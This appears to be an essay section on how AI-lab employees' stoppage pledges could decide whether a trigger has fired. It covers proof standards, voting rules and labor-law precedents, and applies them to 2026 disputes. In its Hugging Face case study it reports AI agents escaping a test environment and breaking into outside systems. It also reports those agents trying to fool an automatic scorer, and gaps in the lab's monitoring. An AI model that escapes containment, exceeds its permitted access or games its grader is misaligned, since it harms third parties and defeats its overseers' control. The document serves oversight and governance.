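OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how people react to a decision made without full reasons. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that if the company had retaliated against the researchers, it would have strong incentives not to admit it, so remaining employees have to wonder whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but accepts that a company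 can have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet. A panel protecting a source would also have good reasons to keep quiet, and some signatories would still suspect it of hiding a weak case. It would start with more trust than OpenAI had, because the signatories accepted its members in advance and the panel wouldn't be judging its own conduct.

The panel can explain a good deal without describing the evidence closely. It can say which parts of the trigger it found proved. It can explain how it interpreted disputed words such as "using", since that exposes nobody. It can also say whether it saw documents or only heard from people, how many independent sources it had, and what Lab A said when asked. It should leave out quotations, dates, document titles and any fact that fewer than about 30 people at the lab could have known. The source's lawyer should check the draft for identifying details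 but have no say in the conclusion.

Signatories would still have to trust that the published summary is fair to the evidence. The panel could also write out its full reasons and show them to one outside reviewer, perhaps a retired judge, who would state publicly whether the summary matches the full reasons. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the evidence, adding a sixth reader raises the chance of a leak from about 2.5% to 3%, which seems worthwhile if it convinces another 20 or 30 signatories.

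A "not fired" verdict needs less explanation, because it doesn't require anyone to risk a job. If the panel rules that way because a monitor was in fact running, it can say that the safeguards were in place and publish nothing about who raised the alarm. This protects that engineer. She may have made an honest mistake, and she still works at Lab A.

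## Writing the decision rule: proof, deadline, majority and ties

Once a panel has the evidence, its members need to know how sure they must be to rule that the trigger has fired, how long they have to decide, and how many of them must agree. If the pledge leaves these rules out, the members will have to set them during the case, when each member can see which rule would produce the verdict she prefers.

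### How sure the decider must be

Let p be the probability that the trigger has fired, given the evidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which 400 people stop work for no reason, and M the cost of a miss, in which Lab A goes on using a dangerous model. A "fired" verdict is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of a "not fired" verdict is p × M. "Fired" is the better ruling when (1 − p) × F is no greater than p × M, which gives

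p ≥ F / (F + M).

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should rule that the trigger has fired when it puts the probability at 25% or above. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A false alarm does more harm when the pledge is to resign than when it is to stop work for three months. If resigning doubles that harm and the harm from a miss stays the same, the 25% threshold rises to 40%.

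Signatories will disagree about how bad each error is, so the drafters could ask the first signatories how likely it must be that the trigger has fired before they would want to stop work. Suppose the answers run evenly from 10% to 50%. Half the group would find a standard at the median, 30%, too low, and in the running example a stoppage needs 75% of the signatories to accept the verdict. A standard of 40% would be high enough for 75% of them.

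The formula also assumes that people follow a "fired" verdict. Suppose they do so with probability s, and that a failed call to stop work has a cost C, because colleagues who saw one stoppage collapse would expect less of the next. The standard then rises to

p ≥ F / (F + M) + (1 − s) × C / [s × (F + M)].

If M is three times F, C equals F and s is one half, the standard doubles from 25% to 50%. The drafters should make this allowance when they write the pledge, because the panel shouldn't know how many signatories are ready to act.

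### Honest belief and objective evidence

American labor law's test for workers who walk out over danger concerns the kind of evidence they have rather than a probability. Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, employees who stop work "in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike. This matters most to workers whose contract forbids strikes.

The leading case began in a Pennsylvania coal mine in April 1971. A ventilation structure collapsed and cut the airflow in one section from the normal 28,000 cubic feet a minute to 11,000. Three foremen had recorded no drop in airflow. About 200 miners voted not to work unless the company suspended all three, and it did. When the company brought two of them back while criminal charges were pending, the miners walked out again and their union refused arbitration.

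An appeals court sided with the miners, remarking that "the arbitrator is not staking his life on his impartial decision". The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974). It held that a union relying on section 502 must present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger, not just an honest belief in it. Otherwise anyone who distrusted a colleague could demand his removal and walk out. Justice Douglas dissented. He thought the majority had dismissed a real danger, since the foremen had falsified safety records in an industry with a long history of fatal disasters.

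A later case shows how much evidence this can require. In May 1981 workers walked out of a Tennessee plant that made armor-piercing projectiles from depleted uranium, which is radioactive and can damage the kidneys. In *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B.* (2002), the Sixth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, accepted that the workers didn't have to prove the plant was abnormally dangerous, only to have a good-faith belief that it was, backed by objective evidence. But the court found their evidence too weak. Most of the exposure measurements were within the limits the regulator used, and the regulator could have closed the plant but hadn't. The court said that a regulator's inaction doesn't prove a workplace is safe, since the regulator may be slow or badly informed, but that it must be given some weight.

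Section 502 probably wouldn't protect most signatories, because it covers dangerous conditions at the place of employment, and a model that endangers the public may pose no special danger to the engineers working on it. Its test is still useful to a drafter. Besides a high enough probability, a pledge could require at least one piece of evidence that someone outside the panel could check, such as a log, a test result or a firsthand account. Otherwise, a rumor could fire the trigger if panel members found it 25% likely, and signatories would have little reason to accept their verdict. The panel can treat an evaluator's silence as the Sixth Circuit treated the regulator's inaction, as evidence against the claim that doesn't settle it.

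### When the deadline passes

The pledge also needs a default rule for when the panel reaches no verdict by the deadline. Suppose any verdict needs three of the panel's five votes, and three members lean towards "fired". If the default is "not fired", Lab A only has to make one of those three ask for more time, which it could do by sending 4,000 pages of logs the day before the deadline.

The opposite default helps people who want a stoppage. If a missing verdict counts as "fired" and three members lean towards "not fired", the stoppage still goes ahead when one of the three falls ill and the organizer is slow to call an alternate. A member who expects to lose the vote could also drag out the discussion to prevent a verdict.

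Letting the panel draw conclusions from Lab A's delay partly addresses the problem. Suppose members think there is a 20% chance that the trigger has fired, and that a lab that had set it off would refuse to answer their questions 80% of the time. If an innocent lab would refuse 40% of the time, to protect its secrets, a refusal raises the probability to 33%. If an innocent lab would refuse 80% of the time, the probability stays at 20%. A refusal is therefore the strongest evidence when the questions are easy for an innocent lab to answer, such as whether a particular monitor was running.

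The pledge can also hand the decision to someone else when time runs out, rather than set a default verdict. The panel might have 14 days, with one extension of seven if three members vote for it. If it still hadn't decided, the question would go to the named outside reviewer, who would have three days to rule on the evidence available. Lab A would gain at most ten days beyond the first 14, and a panel member who stalled would lose her vote.

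If even the reviewer fails to rule, the verdict should be "not fired", and any 20 signatories should be able to reopen the case immediately in front of the alternates. This still rewards delay a little. But with a default of "fired", people would be asked to risk their jobs over a ruling nobody had made, and 300 of them seem unlikely to accept that.

Delay does less harm if the dangerous activity stops in the meantime. In the Gateway case, the trial court ordered the miners back to work but suspended the two foremen until an umpire had ruled. The umpire eventually let the foremen return, so the precaution turned out to be unnecessary, but it had allowed the mine to operate without forcing the miners to trust them.

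A pledge's panel can't suspend anyone at Lab A. It could ask signatories there to avoid working on the disputed model until the panel rules, but those who refused an assignment would identify themselves as signatories before they had the protection of acting as a group. The request should cover only people who can move to other work without explaining why.

### How often five people split

Suppose the trigger has fired and each of the five members independently has a 70% chance of voting "fired". The chance of a three-to-two vote for "fired" is

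10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 31%,

and the chance of a three-to-two vote for "not fired" is about 13%. The panel therefore splits as narrowly as it can about 44% of the time. If the case is so hard that each vote is a coin toss, this rises to about 63%. If each member has a 90% chance of voting "fired", it falls to about 8%. Real members discuss the evidence and influence each other, so narrow splits may be less common than this, but signatories should expect them.

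A higher voting requirement would prevent narrow "fired" verdicts, but it would also make the panel more likely to miss a trigger that has fired. In this table, members vote for whichever answer they think more likely and are right 70% of the time, the trigger is equally likely to have fired or not, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

| Votes needed for "fired" | Misses when it has fired | False alarms when it has not | Average cost per case |
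|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3% | 47% | 0.28 × F |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% | 0.33 × F |
| 4 of 5 | 47% | 3% | 0.72 × F |
| 5 of 5 | 83% | 0.2% | 1.25 × F |

Requiring four votes would more than double the average loss, because the panel would miss nearly half of real triggers. Requiring only two votes would do slightly better than a simple majority, but few signatories would stop work because of a verdict that most of the panel rejected. Signatories who worry about missing real triggers should lower the standard of proof instead of the number of votes. Lowering both would count the same worry twice.

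Some bodies require a large majority for either answer. The committees that rule on credit events, for example, require 80%. On a panel of five, that would mean four votes. If each member is 70% accurate, 44% of cases would end without a verdict and go to the reviewer. Sending them to her is reasonable if she is more accurate than the panel, but then she might as well decide every case herself.

An odd number of members prevents ties only if they all vote. When one of the five drops out and no alternate is available, the remaining four tie about 26% of the time. If a tie means "not fired", Lab A can turn a three-to-two defeat into a win by getting one of the three disqualified. A casting vote for the chair would avoid this, but it would make the chair the obvious target for pressure. The miners' contract in the Gateway case set up a board with two members from each side, and if they couldn't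 agree, the dispute went to an umpire acceptable to both sides. A pledge's outside reviewer can break ties in the same way.

The panel must also decide whether to publish its disagreements. A published dissent lets signatories see that the members took the question seriously, and a split kept secret might leak when it would do the most harm. But a dissent also gives Lab A a respected expert to quote. If 320 signatories would accept a unanimous ruling and a well-written dissent changed the minds of 21 of them, 299 would remain, one short of the 300 needed, and the stoppage would collapse.

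A sensible compromise is to publish the vote count with the verdict, and the written dissent once the stoppage is over. Even without the dissent, signatories can use the count to judge how likely the verdict is to be right. If each member is right 70% of the time and the trigger was as likely as not to have fired, a three-to-two vote for "fired" means a 70% chance that it has, because two votes on each side cancel out. A unanimous vote of five means about 99%. The pledge should explain beforehand that narrow votes are normal and just as binding as unanimous ones.

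### A trigger with two parts

The trigger in the running example has two main parts, the danger threshold and the missing safeguards. Suppose a three-member panel votes as follows.

| Member | Reached the threshold? | Used without the safeguards? | Has the trigger fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security specialist | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
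| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The members will find that the trigger has fired if they vote on each part, but not if they vote once on the whole question. Only the method of voting differs, so whoever chooses it also chooses the verdict. Legal theorists call this conflict between the two results the doctrinal paradox.

The method of voting can change the result fairly often. Suppose both parts are true and each member of a panel of five independently has a 70% chance of recognizing that each part is true. Voting part by part gives the correct verdict about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for a single vote on the whole. The two methods therefore give different results in about 22% of such cases.

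When only one part of the trigger is true, part-by-part voting leads to a wrong "fired" verdict about 14% of the time, compared with 7% for a single vote. Assuming a missed trigger is three times as bad as a false alarm, a single vote would be better only if such cases were more than nine times as common as real triggers.

Voting by parts also produces reasons that a majority supports. The labor dispute at the Tennessee plant shows what can happen without them. In 1992 three of the four members of the National Labor Relations Board voted to dismiss the workers' case, but no majority agreed on the reasons. An appeals court sent the case back in 1995 because it couldn't tell what the Board's position was. The Board ruled the other way in 1999, and in 2002, 21 years after the workers walked out, the Sixth Circuit threw out that ruling too, partly because of the delay.

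The pledge should therefore list the questions in the order the panel must answer them. For example, if Lab A has rewritten its safety framework, the panel has to decide which version applies before it can decide which safeguards the lab promised. The list might look like this:

1. Which version of the lab's framework applies?
2. Has the model reached the highest threshold in that version?
3. Is the lab using the model, as the pledge defines use?
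4. Is any safeguard that the framework promises for that level missing?

The panel decides each question by majority vote, and a member who is outvoted on one question accepts the result when she votes on the next. The panel takes no final vote on the verdict, because it follows from the answers. The panel must not add or split questions during a case, since that would let the chair choose the method of voting.

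Each extra question gives the panel another chance to miss a real trigger. If the panel has to find four parts true, and each member has a 70% chance of recognizing each, it will reach the correct verdict only about 49% of the time. Drafters can avoid much of this error by making some parts easy to judge. If members are 90% accurate on two of the four, the panel will be correct about 69% of the time.

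The standard of proof needs adjusting too. If each of two independent parts only has to be 25% likely, the panel could rule "fired" when the chance that both are true is about 6%. If each part has to be at least 50% likely, the chance that both are true is at least 25%, which is the standard for signatories who consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. The drafters can therefore have the panel decide whether each part is more likely true than not, a familiar test that signatories may accept more readily than a 25% standard. This test is too strict when one part is beyond dispute. If Lab A admits that its model has reached the threshold, a 40% chance that a safeguard is missing should be enough to rule "fired", but the panel would rule "not fired".

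### Giving the three jobs to different bodies

If evaluators are working inside the labs, a pledge could split the decider's three jobs among those evaluators, a panel and the signatories, over about 16 days.

1. On the first day, 20 signatories open a case. The organizer sends the listed questions to the panel, and the panel sends its standard questions to all three labs.
2. By day 7, the panel collects the labs' answers, anything an evaluator has published, and any evidence that has reached it through a lawyer.
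3. By day 14, the panel votes on each question and publishes the verdict.
4. If the verdict is "fired", signatories have two days to veto it.

The evaluator doesn't have to agree to anything, and the panel doesn't have to test a model. But several steps now have to go right for a real crossing to trigger the pledge. Suppose the evaluator reports a real crossing 80% of the time, the panel then rules correctly 90% of the time, and signatories let a correct verdict stand 90% of the time. The arrangement then works for only about 65% of real crossings. If the panel can also use other evidence, and finds enough in half the cases the evaluator missed, the figure rises to about 73%. The decision rule should therefore treat the evaluator's report as one source among several and let the panel rule without it.

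The veto should require 101 objections, because the stoppage in the example would collapse at that number anyway, and it is better to find this out before anyone stops work. Signatories would send their objections to the scrutineer who would otherwise have run a vote, and only people who signed before the event could object. A veto does let frightened signatories escape a promise they regret, but it may still be worth having if it persuades cautious people to sign, since they would know that five outsiders couldn't call a stoppage over the objections of a large minority.

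Other combinations suit other kinds of evidence.

| Who finds the facts | Who applies the words | Who can check the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, with other sources | Panel | Signatories, by veto | A real trigger can fail at any stage |
| The panel's technical members | Whole panel | Outside reviewer | The panel may have no access to Lab A |
| Signatories, from public evidence | Signatories, by vote | Scrutineer, for the count only | Voters' own interests affect the result |
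| A government, by publishing an order | Organizer | Anyone who reads the order | The order may come too late |

Whichever combination the pledge adopts, signatories can't skip a stage because the answer seems obvious. The miners' contract in the Gateway case let a safety committee clear an area if it believed there was an immediate danger. The miners walked out after a membership vote, without a formal recommendation from the committee. The appeals court apparently thought the vote was as good as a recommendation. The Supreme Court doubted it, because committee members could lose their seats for acting arbitrarily, and a general vote avoided that check. If 250 angry signatories declared that the trigger had fired, their verdict would similarly lack the reasons and disclosures that the other 150 had relied on when they accepted the panel.

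### How Canada rules on refusals to work

Canada uses a procedure that divides these jobs. The Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), which covers federal employees and industries such as banking and airlines, lets an employee refuse a task if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it is dangerous.

She reports the refusal to her employer, who must investigate with her present and write a report. If they disagree, two members of the workplace safety committee, one from each side, investigate and make recommendations. The employer then decides whether there is a danger. If the employee still disagrees, she can keep refusing, and the case goes to a federal official. The official can decline to investigate if the refusal is frivolous or in bad faith. Otherwise the official rules on whether there is a danger. If the official finds none, she has to return to the task. She has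 ten days to appeal.

Under the Canada Labour Code, a worker needs only reasonable cause to stop work, but the official who rules on the case applies a stricter test, the Code's definition of danger. UCTE's *Dangerous work advisory from the Government of Canada* quotes that definition, which requires a hazard that "could reasonably be expected to be an imminent or serious threat" to someone's life or health. A pledge could copy this by letting 20 signatories open a case on reasonable suspicion and requiring the panel to meet a stricter standard before it finds that the trigger has fired.

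The employee can stay away from the task until the official makes a decision or declines to investigate, so delay works against the employer. The employer can give her other work and assign her task to a qualified colleague, but only if it tells the colleague about the refusal and the reasons for it first, and has reasonable grounds to think the colleague will be safe. This is close to a rule that the trigger counts as fired until someone decides otherwise, and it is tolerable because it usually takes one person off one job. Keeping 400 researchers away while a panel deliberated would be far more disruptive, and no statute would protect them.

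Officials can be slow even with clear legal powers, and Lab A's model could have a successor before they rule. Waits varied in three cases that reached Canada's Federal Court. Prison officers in Quebec refused to work on 3 May 2018 and had a ruling 11 days later, but a tribunal took until May 2021 to confirm it. In the second case, 16 officers waited a month. In the third, an Elections Canada employee waited about eight months to learn that the official considered her refusal frivolous. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program, 2026* (2026) found that the program had trouble resolving complaints within 120 days. The program replied that it consistently met its target of resolving 70% of them in that time.

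The available figures on how often officials uphold refusals come from Ontario, which has its own law, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Global News reported that workers there made at least 265 refusals between February and the end of May 2020 and that the province accepted one, or about 0.4%. Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* gives 172 refusal notices for March, 65 for April and 29 for May.

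This doesn't mean that 264 workers were wrong. The ministry said employers often resolved such concerns before an order was needed, so some refusals may have worked without a ruling. It also said the danger had to come from conditions the worker currently faced, and it handled the other cases as ordinary complaints. A researcher quoted by PressProgress thought the ministry read the right to refuse too narrowly, and said officials tend to take visible, immediate risks more seriously than hidden or delayed ones. A panel ruling on an AI model that hasn't yet harmed anyone could have the same tendency, so the pledge should state whether a danger must be immediate.

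The inspectors may also have been under pressure from their superiors. The Toronto Star's *Many Ontario workers are trying to refuse work due to COVID-19 fears* (2020) reported that the ministry had quietly set up an internal committee to oversee its inspectors' enforcement during the pandemic. At that point the ministry had upheld none of 213 refusals. The committee may only have kept inspectors consistent, but workers had no way to tell. A pledge panel's ruling should name anyone who advised the panel during the case.

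A right of appeal is also of little use to someone who can't read the decision. When a federal official rejected an airline employee's refusal in 2020, her union said she wasn't at first given the investigation report, according to Global News. She had ten days to appeal, but more than two weeks after the ruling, the official in charge wrote that the reports were still unfinished. If a pledge allows an appeal from the panel to the outside reviewer, the time limit should run from the day the panel publishes its reasons.

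## Two disputed cases of 2026 put to each decider

Two disputes in 2026 raised the kind of question a pledge's decider would face. In February, critics argued that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allowed uses the company said it had ruled out. In July, outside experts argued that OpenAI might have crossed its own highest danger threshold. No pledge covered either event, so nobody had to decide whether a trigger had fired, but we can work out from the dates what each decider could have known and when.

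### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it later described as a research prototype it had never meant to release. GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

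OpenAI was slow to realize that it was responsible for the attack. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents.

| Date, 2026 | Days since 13 July | What happened |
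|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | 0 | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents peaks |
| 16 July | 3 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | 7 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it, and says so publicly the next day |
| 25 July | 12 | Fortune quotes outside experts who think the models may have reached "Critical" |
| 28 July | 15 | OpenAI says it has deactivated the prototype and will review the incident under its safety framework |
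| 7 August | 25 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, a separate model, is Critical |
| 18 August | 36 | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some training and admits gaps in its monitoring |
| 26 August | 44 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 1 September | 50 | OpenAI names Astra as its first Critical model |

A signatory inside OpenAI might have known something earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. But the people running the test didn't stop it because of those signs, so most other employees probably didn't know about them.

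### What "Critical" meant in July

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

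Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted three outsiders who leaned towards "yes" on whether the models had reached the threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked very much as if the unreleased model had met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favored "yes" but doubted whether the attack had involved flaws of every severity. OpenAI didn't answer the question, and four days later Nolan reported that it still hadn't confirmed either way.

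Johnston's doubt has limited importance because the phrase about severity applies to only one of the two alternatives. To apply the other, a decider would have had to determine whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the agents had only a high-level goal. Forlini points out that even OpenAI's August report left out the prompt. About 700 agents took part, but the definition concerns what a single model can do. The framework doesn't settle whether a model reaches the threshold if many copies can do together what one can't do alone. Such a model probably does, since anyone who controls it can run many copies.

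The second part of the trigger in the running example is that the lab keeps using the model without the safeguards it promised for that level. This is hard to apply to OpenAI's framework, because the version in force in July listed no specific safeguards for Critical cyber models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified such safeguards. A panel's lawyer could reasonably treat the halt as the promised safeguard, since otherwise a lab could avoid the trigger by never specifying any.

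Signatories might also have cited OpenAI's statement that it had deliberately turned off its deployment safeguards for the test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the framework itself calls for capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI's poor monitoring is harder to excuse. The company admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

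### How the four would have ruled on the July models

Nobody outside OpenAI could have named the lab until 21 July, so the case could hardly have opened earlier. If 20 signatories had opened it that day, a panel with a 14-day deadline would have had to rule by 3 August, or by 10 August with a seven-day extension. A vote would have taken about as long, but the organizer could have ruled on the afternoon the case opened.

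| By this date | Vote | Panel | METR as evaluator | Organizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | No lab to accuse | No lab to accuse | No lab to examine | No lab to accuse |
| 21 July | Could start, with only OpenAI's account | Could send OpenAI questions | No findings | Could rule on OpenAI's account |
| 25 July | Would probably follow the experts in the press | Could compare the experts' views with the framework | No findings | Could repeat the experts' views but not test them |
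| 28 July | "Not fired" on the prototype, if voters noticed that OpenAI had shut it down | "Not fired" on the prototype, with reasons | No findings | "Not fired" on the prototype, unless she had already ruled |
| 7 August | New question about Astra, with almost no evidence | New case, with new questions to OpenAI | Assigned only to July's events | Could confirm OpenAI's statement but not judge the risk |
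| 26 August | Could read the reports on July | Could check its July reasoning | Findings on the agents' behavior | Could circulate the reports |
| 1 September | Threshold settled, safeguards unclear | Threshold settled, safeguards still to judge | Could help only if OpenAI let it test Astra's safeguards | Could announce that the threshold was settled |

The organizer's speed would have been a disadvantage. On 21 July she would have had little except OpenAI's preliminary account. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that a security company had listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. If she had immediately ruled that the trigger had fired, 400 people might have stopped work over a prototype that OpenAI had already switched off.

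"Not fired" was the better ruling on the prototype, even if it was Critical, because the trigger requires a lab to keep using the model and OpenAI had stopped. Some signatories would have felt cheated, since the attack had already happened. Drafters who want a stoppage to punish past conduct as well as end present danger have to write that into the trigger.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because OpenAI kept it in use. The company had rated it High, one level below Critical. A panel would have needed to know whether Sol could have carried out the attack without the prototype, which, according to Forlini, led the effort. OpenAI had published nothing by 3 August that answered this, so a careful panel would probably have ruled "not fired" on Sol for lack of proof and said that new evidence could reopen the question.

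A vote would have gone wrong more easily. Most signatories at the other labs would have known only what they read, and three experts quoted in one article could have swayed hundreds of votes. Many people would also have voted based on whether the attack frightened them. Signatories at OpenAI had one advantage, because the framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation on its danger level, with some limits for sensitive material. If dozens had asked in the week after the disclosure, none would have stood out. They would still have needed a lawyer's help to pass the answer to a panel.

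METR and Redwood had the best evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents reasoned about what they were doing. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and their report came 23 days after the panel's first deadline. Forlini's summary of the report covers how the agents cooperated and why they attacked, but includes no finding on the threshold.

The report corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents were after the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This correction might have overturned a ruling on a trigger about models deceiving their developers, but not a ruling on the threshold, because it did not change what the models were capable of.

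### When OpenAI's doubts moved to Astra

A "not fired" verdict on 3 August would have looked bad within four days. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Signatories who remembered only that the panel had cleared OpenAI might have thought the panel had been fooled. A verdict should therefore name the model and the date it covers.

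OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Whether this broke its promise depends on which sentence of the framework a decider relies on. If OpenAI only had to specify safeguards before resuming development, it had arguably done so by 18 August, when it described its new rules for isolation and monitoring. But the framework also requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is under development, so somebody has to judge whether the new controls work. Inside OpenAI, everyone involved in that judgment has a stake in the answer. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

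If signatories had opened a second case on 7 August, the panel would have had to rule by 20 August, or by 27 August with an extension. Either deadline would have come before OpenAI reached its own conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

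Suppose that in August the panel saw a 60% chance that Astra was Critical and an independent 30% chance that OpenAI was running it without a promised safeguard. The chance that both were true was 18%, below the 25% standard for signatories who consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. On 1 September the first figure would have risen to 100% and the chance that the trigger had fired to 30%, so the panel would have ruled "fired" without learning anything new about the safeguards. If it had to find each part more likely than not, it would have ruled "not fired" both times. Drafters need to choose between these tests before a lab makes such an admission, because the choice would have decided this case.

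The evidence that Astra's safeguards worked came largely from OpenAI. In one of its tests, based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. A panel could have asked OpenAI to let an outside team repeat that test, and a refusal would have justified more doubt.

It would also have needed a good lawyer, because the dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, without the required protections against a model that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called the framework's language ambiguous.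 The framework's table mentions autonomy in the column describing the risk but doesn't make it a condition in the column of required safeguards, which favors the watchdog's reading without settling the dispute.

A lab that writes an ambiguous rule can later explain what it meant or change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, when the imagined second case would have been under way. The pledge should give the panel the final decision on what the lab's text means and should require it to use the version in force when the case opens.

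### A Pentagon contract few people could read

The facts of the second dispute were in a contract. In late February, while Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on military use, more than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to insist on the same limits. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was working on a Pentagon contract that would include the safety guidelines Anthropic wanted.

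OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February and said it kept the red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics who studied the wording found loopholes. Google was still negotiating on 27 April, when hundreds of its AI researchers urged its chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed by the end of April.

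Suppose the 400 signatories had pledged to stop work if one of their companies let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. A decider would first have to know whether "let" refers to what the contract permits or to what the military does. The decider can judge what is permitted by reading the contract, but actual use could go unproved for years because it may be classified and the company may not see all of it.

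Even then, the wording can mislead. A contract might include a clause that the military "will not conduct domestic surveillance except as the law permits". This refers to the red line but forbids only what is already illegal. If the law lets an agency buy large amounts of personal data and analyze it with AI, the clause does too. The decider would have to read the definitions, check whether the contract's limits change when the law does, and find out what the company could do if the military broke the terms.

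A vote in the days after OpenAI's announcement would mostly have measured how much employees trusted Altman. Some would have read the critics, but few could have checked the critics' claims against the full contract. Signatories at Google would also have been voting on a rival's deal while their own company negotiated a similar one.

External evaluators would have been little help, because testing a model doesn't show what a contract permits. A US government institute would have been an even worse choice, because the government was the other party to the contract. The organizer could have published the competing interpretations, but unless she was a lawyer, she would have had no good way to choose between them.

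A panel suits this case if it has enough lawyers. The panel proposed earlier has only one, so it would probably read the contract no better than that lawyer would alone. If a lawyer who knows military contracts interprets such a clause correctly 85% of the time, a majority of three who judge independently would be right about 94% of the time. The members should also have agreed to rule by a deadline, unlike IASEAI, whose promised poll on this dispute never took place.

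The panel's main difficulty would have been getting the contract. OpenAI's refusal to show it would have proved little, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep defense contracts private. Suppose a company would refuse 80% of the time if its contract respected the red lines and 95% of the time if its contract broke them. If the panel initially put the chance of a breach at 50%, a refusal would raise its estimate only to about 54%. The panel might do better to ask for only the clauses on permitted use, or for permission to have one lawyer with a security clearance read them.

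If the panel had obtained those clauses at once, it could have ruled by 12 March, 46 days before the Google researchers' letter. Even a "not fired" verdict would have helped Google's staff, because the panel's reasons would have shown them which phrases to demand and which to distrust.

The signers of the April letter asked Google not to provide its AI for classified work at all, which would need much less interpretation as a trigger. If a pledge had used it, the organizer could have announced that the trigger had fired as soon as Google confirmed a classified deal. Fewer people would probably sign such a pledge, because it would also rule out classified work they consider harmless.

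### What is easier to see afterwards

In September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and called it the first model it had designated at that level, so it had not given the July prototype the same rating. The September rating doesn't show that the prototype was Critical too, or that the experts who said "yes" about it in July were right.

OpenAI also wrote its statements when no pledge depended on them. It announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra within a day of reaching that conclusion. If the announcement could have made 400 researchers stop work, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted different wording or more time, and the decider would have had less evidence than the timeline suggests.

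Both disputes also became public, which makes a vote and the organizer look like better deciders than they would in many other cases. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company's employees might have been the only people who could learn of the danger. Signatories at other labs and the organizer would then have had no information to judge by unless someone with access had told them.

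### Which decider suits which trigger

The two disputes take different skills to decide. Deciding whether the running example's trigger has fired takes several of these skills at once, because the trigger combines a capability with a company's conduct.

| What the trigger depends on | Example from 2026 | Where the proof is | Best-placed decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's capability | Whether the July prototype was Critical | Test results and how experts interpret them | A panel with machine-learning and security experts, helped by evaluators |
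| A company's conduct | Whether OpenAI ran Astra without promised safeguards | Logs, and the people who run the systems | A panel with protected sources, or with reports from evaluators inside the lab |
| The meaning of a document | Whether OpenAI's contract kept the red lines | The full text | A panel made up mostly of lawyers |
| The existence of a document | Whether a company has signed a contract for classified work | An official announcement | The organizer |

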